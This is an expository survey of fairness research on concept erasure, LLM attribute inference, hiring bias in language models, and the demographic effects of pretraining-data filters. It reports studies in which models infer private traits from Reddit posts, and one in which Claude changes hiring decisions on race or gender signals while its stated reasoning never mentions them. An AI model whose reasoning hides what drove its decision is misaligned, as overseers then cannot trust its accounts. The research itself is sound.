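In a group of 100 women and 100 men, 90 of the women and 40 of the men are nurses and the rest are surgeons, so β is 0.5. If you draw a random woman and a random man, there is a 54% chance that she is a nurse and he is a surgeon, a 4% chance of the reverse, and a 42% chance that they have the same job. Guessing that the nurse is the woman, and tossing a coin when the jobs match, is right 54% + 21% = 75% of the time, as the formula predicts.

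A representation that identifies everyone's job perfectly therefore reveals gender with an AUC of at least 75%, even if a developer has erased everything else. If a representation carries no information about gender, a classifier built on it must label the same share of women and men as nurses, apart from chance variation. Whatever that share is, the classifier will be wrong for at least a quarter of the people on average. If it labels 65% of each group as nurses, for example, it will label at least 25 female nurses as surgeons and at least 25 male surgeons as nurses. A developer who reports that gender is gone and that job accuracy is still above 75% on these 200 people has made a mistake.

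### Erasing overall or within each task label

One solution would be to remove only the gender information that a person's job doesn't reveal, so that nobody could tell a female nurse from a male nurse. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that this aim conflicts with the aim of LEACE.

Their argument for linear scores supposes that a score averages m for surgeons and m + d for nurses, and that these averages are the same for women and men, so the score provides no information about gender beyond the job. The average score is then m + 0.9d for women and m + 0.4d for men. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, so 0.5d must be zero. In general, βd must be zero, so if the job and gender are associated at all, d is zero and the score can't distinguish nurses from surgeons.

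A score that keeps its information about the job has to break the other condition. Let the original score be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. To equalise the overall averages, an eraser can subtract 0.5 from every woman's score. Female nurses now have 0.5 and male nurses 1, while female surgeons have −0.5 and male surgeons 0. The overall averages match, but among nurses the score now reveals everybody's gender. The score also predicts the job less reliably, because female nurses are only half as far from male surgeons as before, so noise is more likely to mix them up.

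He and colleagues show that the same conflict arises when nonlinear methods aim for complete independence between the vector and the attribute. They propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the group averages separately within each task label and does not change whatever follows from the label itself.

The experiments use only images. On photographs of celebrities' faces, information about the erased attribute survived LEACE among images with the same task label in all four encoders. On chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of about 88%. After LEACE, a probe could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the vectors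 did worse than the diagnosis alone, which an auditor might take for success. The within-label variant recovered most of the task accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. The proof applies to vectors from any source, including text, but the size of these effects in text encoders is an open question.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already pointed out that gender can be undetectable overall in a set of biographies while a classifier restricted to nurses still recovers it. In each round of their occupation experiments, they therefore trained the classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. By He and colleagues' argument, a method that succeeds within every occupation must leave gender partly recoverable in the dataset as a whole.

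Hiding gender overall suits developers who want demographic parity, although orthogonalization, which hides an attribute in this way, lowered the quality of the admitted class in Isley and colleagues' experiment. Hiding gender within each label is a better fit for equal true positive rates, which compare people who deserve the same answer.

### Keeping the task information

SPLINCE is meant to limit how much task information is lost when an attribute is erased. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's requirement that the vectors have no covariance with the attribute, and also require that their covariance with the task label stay unchanged. SPLINCE is the projection that meets both requirements while changing the vectors least.

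They also prove that LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions if a developer retrains the final linear layer on the erased vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Both methods remove the same direction, and the retrained layer can compensate for any other difference between them. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only if the developer uses a penalty or keeps the old final layer.

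Holstege and colleagues tested the case with a penalty on the biographies, using a fine-tuned BERT to separate professors from everyone else. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data. The stronger the correlation, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and job with the lowest accuracy.

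To test the case with the old final layer, they gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

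| Model | Projection | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the legitimate information that a waiter is a man, though it made Llama 2 rely on that fact more than before. The proof by He and colleagues also covers SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE preserves the task signal by design, it has to leave some information about the attribute among examples with the same task label whenever the attribute and the task labels are associated.

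### Nonlinear erasure on text

SPLINCE protects only against linear classifiers. Most recent work on text has tried to protect against neural probes as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on BERT's vectors with several kinds of nonlinear probe and scored each method by its most accurate probe. On the biographies and two sets of tweets, even after the best earlier method, the probe was 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group.

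Their own method, Obliviator, minimises a statistic called HSIC, which measures how strongly smooth functions of the vector correlate with the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Obliviator alternates between training a network to lower HSIC and rearranging the result so that the remaining task information is easier to use. It reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance, but accuracy on the main task also fell, and it fell further when one dialect supplied most of the happy tweets. Hiring records are often unbalanced too, so erasure would probably reduce accuracy most where an employer would want to use it.

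Removing the last few points of leakage can greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), after a method matched the distributions of the two groups' vectors, a probe predicted gender on the biographies with 56.8% accuracy and a classifier predicted occupation with 68.5% accuracy. A stronger setting lowered gender accuracy to 54.0% and occupation accuracy to 54.2%.

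*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports the best figures so far. The method trains one network to compress each vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a second network to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender label. Since the second network is given the gender label, the code doesn't need to contain gender, and an HSIC penalty helps remove any gender information that remains. The developer then uses only the code. The procedure needs gender labels but no occupation labels.

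The table compares the method with two versions of Obliviator on the biographies, at about the same level of leakage. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Encoder | Probe's accuracy for gender | Occupation, no erasure | Occupation, Obliviator | Occupation, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56% to 61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 50% to 70% | 76% |
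| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 66% to 74% | 81% |

With a stronger penalty on BERT's vectors, the probe's accuracy for gender fell from more than 99% before erasure to 54.7%. Occupation accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points to 72.3%. This method removes far more gender information than scrubbing does. Part of the loss in occupation accuracy is unavoidable because gender and occupation are associated in the biographies.

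There are reasons to discount these results a little. For each method, the researchers trained five versions and reported the one with the best trade-off. The theory behind the method also assumes that everything worth keeping in the vector is independent of gender, which the researchers call idealised. Accuracy close to the majority share does not prove that the attribute is gone, either. When the researchers tested the tweet codes directly for dependence on dialect, they found none in samples of 1,000 tweets, but found it in at least half of the samples of 5,000. A decision model trained on hundreds of thousands of documents would have much more data to learn from.

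Simai and colleagues also measured fairness as the root mean square gap in true positive rates between groups. On the tweets, their codes gave a gap of about 4 percentage points between the two dialects, with sentiment accuracy of roughly 70%. Obliviator without sentiment labels barely reached 60% at the same gap. For the biographies, they report the gap for a different use of the method, in which they converted the women's vectors into male versions and fed them to an occupation classifier trained on the original vectors. With BERT, the classifier was right 78.2% of the time, and the gap between women and men was still 10.5 points.

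Panda and colleagues got about the same gap, with higher accuracy, by only scrubbing the biographies and fine-tuning BERT. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare exactly. For example, fine-tuning alone improves accuracy. But a gap of this size remained even after the conversion changed a gender probe's prediction for more than 99% of the vectors. This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' idea that the biographies of women and men differ in more than their gender markers.

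## Large language models and the filtering of their training data

A company that pretrains a large language model on web text can't delete a column for sex, as a bank can with its loan records, because information about gender, race and age is in the names, anecdotes, spellings and subjects of billions of pages. Users also need the model to know much of this information. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out that a lender may want to exclude gender from its decisions, while someone drafting an email about a situation where gender matters needs the model to understand it, and a doctor may need it to consider sex and pregnancy.

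A company that uses a finished large language model can withhold a protected attribute by leaving it out of the prompt for each decision. The model's developer can withhold it earlier by filtering the pretraining text, but in practice developers filter to remove offensive or low-quality pages, not to hide anyone's gender or race.

### What models infer from ordinary writing

Leaving an attribute out of the prompt often doesn't hide it, because the model can infer it from the rest of the text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a Reddit user who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

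Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They read the comments and, where they could, labelled each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They gave the models the comments and asked them to name the same attributes. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. With three guesses, accuracy reached about 95%. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models were 240 times faster than human labellers and cost a hundredth as much.

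The 84.6% measures how often GPT-4 matched a careful human reader when the comments contained something to find, so it does not mean that GPT-4 could identify most attributes of most Reddit users. With 520 people and eight attributes there were 4,160 possible labels, but the researchers could assign only 1,184, and they put about three-quarters of those in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. However, the human readers could also see which forums the comments came from, and the models could not.

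How well newer models infer demographic attributes still depends on the clues in the text. In 2026, Gemini 3 Flash identified gender almost perfectly from CVs with stereotyped hobbies, but Claude identified it correctly for only 69% of single short posts.

### When an inferred attribute changes a hiring decision

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how demographic signals affect language models' hiring decisions. They asked models whether to interview applicants based on 111 real CVs for IT jobs, and varied the name on each CV to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

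With short prompts, the models treated the groups almost identically. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page.

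Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap between demographic groups, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Reading the models' reasoning would not have helped an employer notice this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 of the CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks tested a clue to race that ordinary scrubbing would miss. They anonymised the CVs and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White and in the same two cities. Four open models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. The largest gap in this test and a related one was 7.6 points.

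A college also signals prestige and region, so the preference might not be about race. The researchers' best evidence that it is comes from editing the models. They ran a separate set of prompts, in which names signalled race, through each model and subtracted one group's average internal vector from the other's. After rescaling, this gave a race direction u. For each word in a new prompt, at every layer, they replaced the model's vector v with

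v′ = v − (v·u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If the averages are 2 and 4, b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant to 3. They did the same for gender. Although the direction came from names, the edit also shrank the gap between the colleges. In all the tests, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1.

The edit also lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. With the realistic prompts, it raised the share of applicants Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But the largest gap in their main results was 12 points. Closing gaps of that size for both race and gender by raising the lower groups would lift the average acceptance rate by only about 12 points, so part of the 13.5-point rise probably has another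 cause.

### Dialect and indirect questions

Other clues to race, such as dialect, also work against Black people. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Hofmann and others as evidence that language models discriminate against African American English. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigates why bias persists in models that seem unbiased when questioned directly.

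Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after post-training, the stage that trains a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They used 9,232 prompts, some asking the model how much it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and others asking it to pair the words. The prompts also covered guilt and negative traits.

| | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased model |
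|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

To find out why, the researchers took a smaller version of Llama 3 and copied its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. The post-trained model leaned towards colour, while the version before post-training leaned very slightly towards race. The researchers think that training against racist answers takes effect only when the model represents the topic as race. When they replaced the vectors with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", the biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Making the model more aware of race therefore reduced the bias, whereas withholding protected attributes is meant to reduce bias by making a model less aware of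 them.

The colour reading also weakens the result. If a model takes "black" to be a colour, pairing it with a revolver or with guilt may reflect the colour of guns and old metaphors more than any association with Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model made the anti-Black pairing 38.5% of the time, less than chance.

### Internal scores for competence

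*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent*, from August 2026, looked for demographic associations that don't appear in a model's answers. The researchers wrote sentences by supposed experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices, and subtracted the model's average vector for the novices from its average for the experts. The result, e, is a direction for expertise. A user's expertise score is

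E = h · e / ‖e‖,

where h is the model's vector at the end of the prompt. Pushing the vectors along e made the answers harder to read, so the direction does influence what the model writes.

Three small models then answered 100 questions from each of 20 professions, with an added line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The researchers compared the expertise score with the answer's reading level, averaged from two standard formulas. The expertise scores varied between groups, but with no common pattern. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but it changed with income in all three models.

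In a hiring task built on Karvonen and Marks's CVs, pushing Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it away from expertise cut the rate to 24.8%. Without any push, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

For race and gender, this is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's claim that tests of outputs miss such associations. The paper also reports no significant differences by gender or race in the experiment with professional questions. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is a poor predictor of that model's hiring decisions. The income result is better supported because it appears in the answers themselves.

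### Reducing stereotypes while keeping recognition

Concept erasure is meant to make an attribute unrecoverable, which would make a general-purpose model less useful if users need it to recognise that Ming is usually an Asian name. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025; EACL, March 2026), Shan and Mueller tested whether a model can lose a stereotype but keep that kind of knowledge.

Shan and Mueller gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and told it to write a demographic label next to each. For 400 first names, there is a correct label, and the model got gender right 87.3% of the time and race 94.9%. For 41 professions, such as nurse and engineer, any label is a stereotype. They measured stereotyping with a statistic that is zero if the model spreads its labels evenly over the groups and grows as the labels become more lopsided.

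They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In each layer, they found the 100 features that most influenced the labels the model chose for names and set them to zero. Removing the gender features cut the stereotyping of professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. Removing the race features cut stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%.

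Accuracy apparently held up because the most influential features responded mainly to formal and technical language and rarely to demographic words. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate a formal style with certain groups, and that removing those features disrupted this association but left explicit knowledge about names intact.

The result depends heavily on how a developer picks the features. When Shan and Mueller instead removed the features that correlated most with race in the professions task, accuracy on names fell by 14.5% and stereotyping barely fell. Removing only the features that both methods selected could raise race stereotyping by more than 95%. Even the successful edit moved the labels for engineers and sheriffs closer to an even spread but made those for janitors and carpenters less even.

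So a developer can reduce stereotyped answers without removing information about race and gender from a model, at least in this setting. But the gender improvement was small, and the answers for nearly every profession stayed the same. The prompts also forced the model to choose a label, when the best answer to "engineer: Black, White, Asian or Hispanic?" is to decline. Results may differ for other requests, such as a story about an engineer.

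### How developers filter pretraining text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and sorts their filtering methods into eight types. Early developers relied on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones trained a classifier to keep pages that resemble trusted sources, used another classifier to remove toxic text, or deleted passages containing words from a list. Some blocked particular websites, involved people in choosing the data, or applied an internal safety policy. Many recent reports contain little detail, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 do not mention filtering for harmful content.

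None of these filtering methods targets a protected attribute, so a model trained on the filtered data can still learn to recognise a person's gender or dialect.

### Which groups the filters remove

The word list used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages, consists mostly of sexual terms. Deas and colleagues compared C4 with and without this filter. By their counts, it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language, their term for African American English.

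Across 12 collections of training text, the share of documents in African American Language ranged from 0.18% in one with little filtering to 0.0009% in one restricted to educational pages. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

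These counts rely on the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues, which was developed on tweets and works badly on web pages. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts that the model had rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts that passed the word list reinforced stereotypes, and the rate was higher without the list. Filtering less would therefore add some harmful caricatures along with the genuine writing.

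Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on mentions of named people in samples of web pages from August 2024. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a public database. "Post-colonial" in the table is their term for people from outside the West and members of minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
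| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that filters for harmful content remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Among Western women, the profession these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which explains part of the gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier set aside the two similarity filters, which removed more mentions of men, because these filters let most toxic text through.

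The similarity filters, though, matter much more for the make-up of the training data. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. According to the table, the C4 word list lowers that share to 21.2%, and the Reddit filter raises it to 24.7%. Neither comes close to offsetting the shortage of women in the original pages.

A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covered more identities. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans.

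These rates are easy to misread because they are calculated only from sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The word list flags 10 about the first group and the other filters flag one more, while the list flags 50 about the second and the other filters flag another 50. The list's rate is 91% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it removes five times as many sentences about the second. A similar effect may explain part of the 99.3%, since the two classifiers flagged very few of the sentences about Central Americans.

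The guardrail results are better evidence because guardrails, separate models that block unsafe text while a system is in use, played no part in selecting the sentences. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people.

Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. But the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often filters are wrong in general.

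None of these audits trained a model on the filtered text. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of two otherwise identical language models, one pretrained with demographic content and one without, so how such filtering affects a model's decisions is unknown. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave studying models trained on filtered data to future work.

The closest evidence comes from filtering other kinds of content. Stranisci and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out toxic text made models produce less unsafe text but do worse on benchmarks, and filtering out medical text reduced their medical ability. They also cite a 2021 study by Xu and others, in which filtering text with identity terms could make a model work less well for the communities concerned. If demographic content behaves the same way, filtering it would make models less accurate for the affected groups, and models would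 still receive prompts with many clues to people's demographics.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be unaware

Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness through unawareness is impossible for general-purpose language models because personal attributes pervade ordinary text and removing them would damage it. Their example is a sentence about Alice, whose childhood in Portugal made a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and if a developer replaces it with "a country", readers can no longer work out that Alice visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

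Clues in style are even harder to remove. For instance, people of lower social status tend to use "I" more, and making a text gender-neutral in a language with grammatical gender might require new words. Which attributes count as sensitive also depends on the task, and a model without any information that is sensitive in some task would be of little use for most tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether a model was trained without sensitive information, because developers publish so little about their training data.

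Several of these points show only that unawareness would be difficult, not that it is impossible. Developers could, for example, publish more about their data if a law required it. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new frameworks might get around the problem.

A different reply is that unawareness should apply to the prompt instead of the training data. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines it as

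M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ),

where M is the model, θ its trained parameters, X the input and X∖A the input without the explicit mention of a social group. The model satisfies this if removing the mention leaves the output unchanged, whatever it learned in pretraining. An employer can test that for a single hiring prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's short prompts the models came close to passing a similar test, since changing the names made almost no difference. But the test covers only explicit mentions, and a model that passed it could still prefer applicants from Howard to applicants from Georgetown.

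A narrower use also removes some of the other obstacles. A hiring tool has one purpose, a known set of protected attributes and a fairly stable group of applicants. Anthis and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models in specific contexts. They doubt that a model can be fixed for every context at once, which they thought would need a degree of precision that no method had in 2024. Editing a model only while it performs one task, as Karvonen and Marks did, avoids part of that problem, but it can still have unwanted side effects. One of Shan and Mueller's edits cut gender and race stereotyping by almost 10% each, but the model then gave "bachelor's degree" as the qualification for far too many jobs, and its error on education rose by 75.5%.

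## Measuring and correcting bias when the attribute is not recorded

A company that never records gender cannot calculate the gap in true positive rates between men and women, because it does not know which applicants are women. Its overall figures can still look good. If 400 of its 1,000 applicants are qualified and its model selects 320 of those 400, the overall true positive rate is 80%.

| | Qualified | Qualified and selected | True positive rate |
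|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Men | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Without a gender field, the company can fill in only the first row. Even if it learned from industry statistics that a quarter of qualified applicants are women, the overall rate of 80% would be consistent with any rate for women from 20% (if the model selected every qualified man) to 100%. A swap audit needs no group data, but a model that receives only scrubbed text passes it automatically.

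### Guessing the attribute from names and addresses

The usual substitute is to impute the attribute, which means estimating it from other information about the person. For race in the United States, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses BISG to compare how well AI systems work for different racial and ethnic groups. The probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r is

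P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Take a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% White, and an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The odds that the person is Black are 0.4/0.6 × 3 = 2, so the probability is 67%. The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each group.

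The system keeps each person's estimated probability of belonging to each group rather than assigning them to one. If someone has a two-thirds probability of being Black and a one-third probability of being White, an auditor can weight their result by two-thirds in the Black error rate and one-third in the White error rate. This avoids treating an uncertain group membership as certain, but errors in the probabilities can still affect the estimated disparity.

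*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when auditors use imputed race as a category in a regression, each group's coefficient becomes a weighted mixture of several groups' effects. Suppose the true positive rate is 90% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants, and a fifth of the people in each imputed group belong to the other. If those errors are random, the audit would show rates of 82% and 58%, a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

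The mistakes are often not random, which can widen the gap. Suppose the formula recognises only the Black applicants who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the model selects 30% of the qualified Black applicants there and 70% of those elsewhere. If half of the qualified Black applicants live in each type of neighbourhood, their true rate is still 50%, but the audit's estimate is 30%. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. The regression study recommends treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

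### Fair to the imputed group, unfair to the real one

Developers also use imputed groups to correct a model. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove that this correction can fail for the true groups even when it works perfectly for the imputed ones. They call the result folklore and include a proof because they could not find one to cite.

Their counterexample can be illustrated with 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. A classifier infers each person's group from their other features and is right for 90% of them. Its only errors are labeling 20 members of A as B. The developer then adjusts the model until its scores have the same distribution in both inferred groups.

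| Imputed group | Real group | People | Scores in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 | 40 |
| B | A | 20 | 0 |
| B | B | 100 | 60 |

Half of each imputed group has a low score (40 of 80 and 60 of 120), so the model satisfies demographic parity for the imputed groups. But 40% of the people actually in A and 60% of those actually in B have low scores. The 20 members of A who were wrongly labeled as B all had high scores, which made B look better off than it was.

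A second counterexample starts with a rule that is fair when it uses people's real groups. When a developer gives it imputed groups instead, 25% of one group and 50% of the other get scores in the top half. Some earlier studies prove that fairness towards imputed groups carries over to real ones under certain assumptions, but Generali Lince and colleagues consider those assumptions often too strong to hold in practice. In their experiments, on tabular data rather than text, imputing the group and then correcting for it still left a gap. Their alternative uses the probability of group membership instead of a single guess. It does not need the attribute for new applicants, but the developer still needs people with known groups to train the classifier that produces the probabilities.

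If no such people are available, a developer can look for groups in the data. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, treat the missing attribute as a hidden class, estimate each person's probability of belonging to each class, and remove from the other features whatever the classes predict. This works only if the hidden classes correspond to the protected groups, and in a set of CVs the clearest classes might instead be junior and senior staff.

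### Names as a training signal

Other methods try to correct a text classifier without deciding who belongs to which group. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) use word vectors for names, which reflect gender and race. When they sorted the names in the biographies dataset into 12 clusters, one contained mostly Asian names and another mostly women's names.

"What's in a Name? Reducing Bias in Bios without Access to Protected Attributes" represents each person by the average of the vectors for their first and last names. During training, it penalises any covariance, within an occupation, between that name vector and the probability the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. For example, if female surgeons' biographies got lower probabilities for "surgeon" than male surgeons', the probabilities would vary with the name vectors and the penalty would rise.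 A second version sorts the name vectors into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters' average probabilities. In both versions the classifier never receives the names as input, so an employer can use it without them.

On a census dataset, where the task was to predict high income, the covariance penalty cut the root mean square gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and the race gap from 12.0 to 8.0, while the average true positive rate fell by half a point. This test was close to using labels, because the dataset had no names and the researchers generated them from each person's recorded race and gender. On the biographies, which had real names, the covariance penalty cut the gender gap only from 17.3 to 16.8 points, and the cluster penalty cut it to 16.5. Scrubbing alone cut it to 11.1, and adding the cluster penalty brought it to 10.7.

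Romanov and colleagues think overfitting explains part of the weak result, since the classifier had more than 11,000 word features. With the stronger of two settings for the cluster penalty, the gap was about 5 points on the training biographies, but this improvement did not carry over to new ones. They also had to infer race from names to measure the race gap, so those figures have the weaknesses of any figures based on an imputed attribute.

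### Using easy examples as a sign of bias

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, start from the idea that a model which relies on gender makes predictable decisions. They train a second classifier, the success detector, to predict from the main model's vector whether the main model will get the answer right. The detector does not receive the correct occupation. If it can still predict success or failure, the researchers take this as a sign that the main model used a shortcut, and give the example less weight:

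weight = (1 − q)^γ,

where q is the probability the detector gave to what actually happened and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example for which q is 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, and one for which q is 0.5 keeps 25%.

On tweets, the gap between dialects fell from 26.7 to 24.0 points with BERT. On the biographies, the gender gap did not fall (13.6 points before and 13.7 after), and accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 82.6%. However, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.81 to 0.69.

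Orgad and Belinkov also tested the same weighting with a detector that predicted the protected attribute, which requires labels for that attribute. This cut the gap to 12.4 points on the tweets and 12.2 on the biographies, or 11.1 when they also scrubbed the biographies. Their analysis suggests that the success detector did worse because it reduced the weight of about 95% of the examples the main model got right but only 22% to 33% of those it got wrong. In many of the misclassified examples, the attribute was easy to detect. Ease of classification is also a poor sign of bias, since a biography that mentions nursing school is easy to classify without using gender.

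Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, extend the idea by attaching a success detector to every layer of the encoder and adding the examples that the main model misclassifies to the set they treat as biased. They then use adversarial training, with the same gradient reversal that other researchers use to hide gender, to make the vectors of examples in that set indistinguishable from the rest.

Their results are much better. With BERT, the gap fell from 24.3 to 13.7 points on the tweets and from 13.5 to 10.1 on the biographies, while accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.2 points. With a detector on only one layer, the gap on the biographies was 12.8, so most of the gain there came from having a detector on every layer. It is not clear why hiding the difference between easy and hard examples narrows the gender gap so much, and the experiments do not show whether the vectors contained less gender information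 afterwards.

### Erasing what people write about themselves

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, from June 2026, uses people's self-descriptions in place of labels. The researchers took answers from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and trained a classifier to predict whether readers had found each answer helpful. The erasure method, H-SAL, has three steps:

1. Compute a vector x for each answer and a vector h for its author's "About Me" text.
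2. Calculate the covariance between every number in x and every number in h, and find the directions in x that vary most closely with the self-descriptions.
3. Remove the strongest 50 of these directions from x.

A self-description may mention a home town, a job or a native language, so removing the information it shares with the author's answers can hide several attributes. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, the gap between authors from five countries fell from 11.5 to 2.0 points with this method. Erasure with country labels left a gap of 3.4 points, but it removed far fewer directions and reduced accuracy less.

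The method relies on correlations that may be too weak to support it. If two quantities each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the guaranteed minimum falls to about zero. A self-description that is only loosely related to gender therefore guarantees nothing about the gender information in the answer.

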